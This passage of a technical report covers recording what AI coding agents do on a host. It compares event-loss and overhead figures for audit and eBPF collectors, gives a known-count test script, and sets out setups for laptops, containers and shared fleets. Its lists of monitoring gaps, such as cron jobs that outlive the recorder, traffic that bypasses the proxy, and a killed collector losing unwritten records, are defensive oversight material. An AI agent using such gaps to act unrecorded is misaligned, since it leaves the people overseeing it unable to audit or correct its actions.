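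0.8 ÷ 100 + 2.9 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.012 microseconds per event

Without these optimisations, eAudit lost more than half its events on many multicore workloads. Its records average 17 bytes, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for auditd.

eAudit is more useful as a benchmark for other collectors than as a product to install. Houssel and colleagues list it as unmaintained, and it is open to the same race over paths as other system-call tracers.

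Sekar and colleagues measured the loss rates for Tetragon and Tracee while trying to log all the system calls needed to trace data through the system, including every read and write. They note that the tools' designers may not have intended this use. A policy limited to file changes and connections would produce far fewer events. However, both tools also lost a significant share of events during a Linux kernel compile, which is much closer to an agent's normal work. Sysdig lost almost none in that test.

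### Why low overhead can be a warning

A collector's overhead looks low when it drops events, because it skips the work of formatting them and writing them to disk. When the file benchmark ran at full speed, CamFlow used about half as much processor time as the benchmark. After Sekar and colleagues slowed the benchmark until CamFlow lost less than 10% of events, CamFlow used 3.6 times as much processor time as the benchmark. The two tests probably ran on different machines, which may explain part of the difference.

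The results for auditd show the same trade-off. In tests by Sekar and colleagues, auditd lost no events but slowed the process benchmark about fivefold and the file benchmark about eightfold, because it made programs wait. SPADE gets its events from auditd, yet in the 2026 study it added only 13.4% overhead to the process workload and lost nearly all events. It seems likely that programs in that study didn't have to wait, and that events were lost instead, either in the kernel's queue or in SPADE's own processing. Sekar and colleagues also tuned each collector, whereas Houssel and colleagues kept the default settings.

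An overhead figure should come with the event loss rate for the same run. It should also be labeled as processor time or added delay, because a collector on an idle core can use a lot of processor time without delaying the command much.

### How agent sessions differ from stress tests

A stress test performs tens of thousands of operations without a break, whereas an agent often waits for its model. Estimates of the waiting time vary with the tasks and the harness. Model inference took 71–98% of running time in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), while *AgentLens* (2026) found that waiting for the model took about 47–78%. Over 144 software tasks, *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured only 40–45% for the model, 13–24% for tools and 31–48% for starting the container and the agent.

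This waiting makes the overhead a smaller percentage of a whole session. If tools run for 30% of the time and a recorder slows them by 12%, the session takes 3.6% longer. The waiting also helps explain why Bao and colleagues measured at most 8% overhead for AgentLoupe on complete tasks.

Event loss depends on the busiest few seconds of a session, so the time an agent spends waiting for the model doesn't protect against it. Suppose a ten-minute session produces 100,000 events, 90,000 of them during a ten-second install. The session averages 167 events per second, but the install produces 9,000 per second. A recorder that can process 5,000 per second falls behind by 40,000 events during the install. If its buffer holds 16,000 events, it loses about 24,000, or 24% of the session's events.

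Agent workloads are uneven in this way. In *TraceLab* (2026), calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of Claude's tool calls but 92% of its tool time. In the AgentCgroup measurements, average processor use was at most 13% of one core, with bursts of one or two seconds. A stress test therefore exaggerates the delay a user would notice, but it is a reasonable way to check whether a recorder can keep up with an install or a build.

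### A test with a known number of events

This script creates 5,000 files and then deletes every fifth one:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
set -e
d=/home/ana/project/known
mkdir "$d"
for i in $(seq 5000); do /usr/bin/touch "$d/known-$i"; done
rm "$d"/known-*[05]
```

With `set -e`, the script stops at the first error, so an exit code of zero confirms that all 6,000 operations succeeded. The procedure is:

1. Save the recorder's loss counters, start recording and run the script.
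2. Wait for the recorder to finish writing, then read the counters again.
3. Count the creations and deletions in the log.
4. Compare the files that should remain according to the log with those on disk.

If the log has one line per event, with the word `create` or `delete` and the path, these commands do steps 3 and 4:

```bash
grep create trace.log | grep -o 'known-[0-9]*' | sort -u > created.txt
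grep delete trace.log | grep -o 'known-[0-9]*' | sort -u > deleted.txt
wc -l created.txt deleted.txt
comm -23 created.txt deleted.txt | wc -l    # should remain, by the log
ls /home/ana/project/known | wc -l          # do remain
```

For other formats, only the search words need to change. Suppose an eBPF recorder gives these results:

| Operation | Expected | Logged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |
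| Delete | 1,000 | 730 | 27% |
| Both | 6,000 | 5,730 | 4.5% |

The combined loss of 4.5% hides a serious problem with deletions. The script starts a new `touch` process for each file, which spreads out the creations, but a single `rm` process makes all the deletions in a quick burst. According to the log, 4,270 files should remain, but the directory contains 4,000. The difference matches the 270 missing deletions. The next command lists them by name:

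```bash
seq -f 'known-%.0f' 5 5 5000 | sort | comm -23 - deleted.txt
```

If the loss counter also rose by 270, the buffer was too small or the reader too slow. If it didn't change, the events disappeared elsewhere, perhaps because of a filter, a rate limit or an overwritten log file. Audit's counter won't match exactly because it counts records, not events. In *go-audit*, an alternative to the auditd daemon, the error "no buffer space available" means the reader isn't keeping up.

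A directory comparison alone would miss the 1,000 files that the script created and deleted, so the expected count is also needed. For connections, the script can make a fixed number of requests to a local test server and use the server's log as the independent record. Wong and Chen do this in their tests and also save the process ID of each short-lived process, so that an event from an unrelated program isn't counted as a success.

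They also tested what happens when the right process is missing from the record and a similar one is present. Their matching method linked the command to the wrong process. Lost events can therefore create false links as well as gaps, so this test is worth running before relying on any automatic attribution. It should also be run with a copy on every core at once, because a recorder that works with one busy core may fail with eight.

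### A developer's laptop

On a laptop, the user's own files are at risk, so being able to restore them matters most. A snapshot before each session covers effects 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 if it includes the home directory and the system directories. If the filesystem doesn't support snapshots, the alternative is a shadow Git repository for the project and separate copies of startup files and other important settings.

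Adding `eslogger` on macOS, Process Monitor or ETW on Windows, or Linux Audit with a separate login for the agent shows which process made a change. These tools come with the operating system or from its vendor, so they need less setup than an eBPF collector. A proxy set through `HTTPS_PROXY` adds the host name for effect 6. For a single risky command on Linux, `try` is a quick alternative, with a fixed delay of about 0.2 seconds.

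The remaining gaps are programs that ignore the proxy settings, processes inside Docker containers on macOS and Windows, and cron jobs that run after the recorder has stopped.

### A Linux container for one task

Running each task in its own container solves much of the attribution problem, because everything in the container belongs to that task. The recommended setup puts the container's whole root filesystem on a ZFS dataset and takes a snapshot before each tool call. It runs an eBPF collector on the host, outside the agent's control, and limits collection to that container. It also gives the container a separate network namespace with a proxy as its only exit.

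Attaching LSM programs to the cgroup would collect the events with the least overhead. However, of the collectors that Houssel and colleagues surveyed, only ProvBPF attaches programs to a cgroup, and it needs a patched kernel. Tracee's in-kernel filter is more practical, provided it passes the known-count test with the selected events. If the provider doesn't allow eBPF, `strace` inside the container is the fallback.

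The container shouldn't have access to the host's Docker socket, so a task that needs Docker should run in a virtual machine with its own engine and recorder. The main remaining gap is that a scheduled job can run unrecorded if someone keeps the container or copies its files to another machine.

### A fleet of shared hosts

On a shared host, one agent's activity can leave gaps in another agent's record. An install in one container can fill a shared eBPF buffer and cause it to drop events from all the others. With Linux Audit, the same install can instead delay other users' commands. The best arrangement is therefore to give each agent its own dataset and cgroup, run a single eBPF collector for the whole host, and use a proxy that labels connections by agent and tool call. The host-wide collector also covers containers that a shared daemon starts.

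Companies that already manage Linux Audit can use it to record program starts and monitor selected directories, but shouldn't use it to record every read and write. In Sekar and colleagues' tests, Audit produced 26 GB of logs during three minutes of the file benchmark.

The logs should go to another machine as soon as possible, but this can't protect events that are still in memory. In those tests, auditd, Sysdig and CamFlow had tens or hundreds of thousands of unwritten records when the benchmark stopped, and an attacker who killed the collector at that moment could have erased them. eAudit had between a few hundred and about a thousand.

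Administrators should export the loss counters as metrics and mark as incomplete any session during which events were lost. They should also repeat the known-count test after each kernel or collector update, with several containers busy at once. Agents that need root access or run untrusted code are safer in separate virtual machines, because processes in ordinary containers share the host's kernel with the collector. Snapshots still don't cover changes on remote servers.
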